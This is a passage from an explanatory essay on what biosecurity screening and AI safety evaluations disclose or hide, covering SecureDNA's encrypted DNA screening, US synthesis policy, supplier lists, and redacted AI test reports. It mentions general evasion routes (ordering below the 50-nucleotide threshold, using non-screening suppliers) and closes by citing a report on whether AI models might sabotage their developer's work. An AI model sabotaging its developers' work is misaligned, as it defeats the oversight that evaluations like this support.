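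Biologists routinely order custom DNA from companies that make it. Gammack, a supplier, describes the usual check in the opinion piece *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The company compares each order with sequences associated with pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

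A central service could keep the list of hazards more current than each company could, but it would create two secrecy problems. Customers don't want to send it their sequences, which may be trade secrets. And the service can't send out its full list because, as *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) points out, malicious people could extract and misuse information about biological threats. Esvelt suggested in 2018 that one-way encryption could solve both problems. The 2024 paper describes SecureDNA, a free system built for this purpose, which screens orders of 30 base pairs or more. Its developers tested it on 67 million base pairs of DNA made by suppliers in the United States, Europe and China.

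SecureDNA uses keyed hashing with an extra step that hides the order from the holders of the key. The supplier's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and turns each into a number *x*. It picks a random number *r* and sends *x*ʳ to the key servers, which raise it to the power of their secret key *k* and return the result. The software then reverses the effect of *r*, which leaves *x*ᵏ, the fingerprint. It compares this with a database of hazard fingerprints that the system's operators made with the same key.

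These calculations use remainders after division by a very large number, but this example uses 23, with *x* = 3, *r* = 4 and *k* = 5. The software computes 3⁴ = 81, which leaves a remainder of 12, and sends 12 to the servers. The servers compute 12⁵, which leaves 18, and return it. In this system, cubing undoes a fourth power, so the software computes 18³, which leaves 13. That is the same remainder as for 3⁵, although the servers never received the 3 or the software the 5. Because *r* is random, the servers can't learn anything about *x* from the number they receive. In the real system, several servers each hold a share of the key, so none can compute fingerprints alone.

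The design hides the hazards from anyone who copies the database, but the system still has to return a decision. A supplier learns that something in the order probably matched a hazard, and so does a customer whose order is refused without another explanation. As with a safety filter, the operators can only slow down someone who submits repeated requests to find out what is refused.

*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) examined these protections using the system's published source code and traffic from a local copy. It found a weakness in how the parts of the system identified each other, though it did not break the cryptography. If a supplier connected to a corrupted server, an attacker could bypass the request limits that protect the list. A later version of the software fixed this. This supports Kerckhoffs's advice from the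 first section. The developers published how the system works and kept only the key and the list secret, so outsiders could find the flaw without learning what was on the list.

Hiding a list is most useful for new hazards. Much of what any screening system checks for is already on public control lists, so hiding those entries achieves little. But if researchers discover that C is dangerous before anyone else has noticed, the operators can add it without announcing it. The drawback is that nobody outside can challenge a hidden entry. The dentist could have challenged his if he had known about it.

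### What screening rules give away

Even a perfect hidden list doesn't help if a customer can avoid screening. According to the 2025 analysis, a malicious customer could use a laboratory that doesn't screen, or buy a synthesis machine for less than $50,000. Policy therefore also has to deal with the list of suppliers that check their orders.

American screening of gene synthesis orders began as a voluntary effort. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private organisations developed screening software for gene synthesis companies in the mid-2000s. According to the government web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (ASPR), a federal framework of April 2024 required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy from suppliers that screen, and an executive order of May 2025 required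 agencies to revise or replace that framework.

The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of NTI, a non-profit security organisation, describes its terms. Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify their customers and report flagged orders. NIST will test the screening systems and maintain the list of sequences of concern and an algorithm for identifying them. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

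Such a policy must disclose some information that is useful to an attacker. Suppliers need to know the threshold of 50, but an attacker who knows it can stay below it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, relays Esvelt's objection that shorter pieces escape the requirement. Lowering the threshold would help more than keeping it secret, which would hardly help because thousands of employees would know it and customers could find it by placing orders.

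The list of certified suppliers is a harder problem, because it could help an attacker find suppliers that do not screen. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) want policies to preserve what they call strategic ambiguity, so that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030. If exactly 80% did and an attacker chose at random, he would have an 80% chance of reaching one that screens, and might be reported to the FBI, but if he could see which suppliers do not screen, he would choose one of those.

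Every laboratory with a federal grant has to know which suppliers it may use, so an attacker can find out too and concentrate on the rest. The attacker can't be sure that those suppliers don't screen, because a supplier without a certificate may still do so voluntarily. A rule that covered every supplier would remove this problem, because all suppliers would then have to screen.

Congress is considering bills that go further. The Senate version, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. California is considering a similar bill. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening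 to keep access to the American market. That incentive is weaker for suppliers with few American customers, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34%.

Screeners have already tried a compromise between publishing a weakness and hiding it. Researchers found that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could evade screening software in computer tests. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that companies shipped fixes before the researchers' paper appeared in October 2025. The researchers also left the most sensitive data with a biosecurity organisation, which checks who is asking before releasing any of it. Lewis and colleagues had recommended such verified access as a compromise in 2018. It lets other experts repeat the work, but someone has to decide who counts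 as an expert.

### What AI developers publish and withhold

Published rules for language models mostly list categories, not specific hazards. For example, a developer's usage policy may prohibit help with biological weapons without naming any.

Tests of dangerous capabilities need more detail, because a test consists of specific questions. The organisations that write them have made different compromises about what to publish. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes the 12 categories of hazard in its AILuminate safety test but hides about 12,000 of the test prompts, mainly to stop developers from training their models on them. This also keeps many harmful requests out of circulation. Outsiders can debate the categories, but they can't check whether a hidden prompt is badly written or in the wrong category.

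WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a test from 2024, makes all of its 3,668 multiple-choice questions public. This was possible because the questions were meant to cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, and those considered too sensitive were removed. Other researchers have used the set widely as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, including in the studies of indirect questioning and unlearning described earlier. Like a list of hazards, the choice of questions could in principle reveal which subjects were regarded as close to a weapon. No published work appears to have tested whether anyone can extract useful hazard labels from the questions.

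Developers face this problem when they publish the results of safety tests. Readers need enough detail to judge a claim that a model gave dangerous help, but that detail may itself be hazardous. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 printed some harmful requests but replaced parts of the replies with a note that they had been removed. Readers could see what kind of failure had occurred without getting the answer. But as with other selective deletions, the gaps show which tasks the model can do unless the developer omits the same details for tasks the model failed.

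Readers also can't tell whether a developer has removed something because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing. In 2025 Anthropic published a redacted report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, and gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the unredacted version. METR could check whether the missing passages changed the conclusions. The public still has to trust METR, but METR can say that a redaction makes the report misleading without publishing the missing passage.
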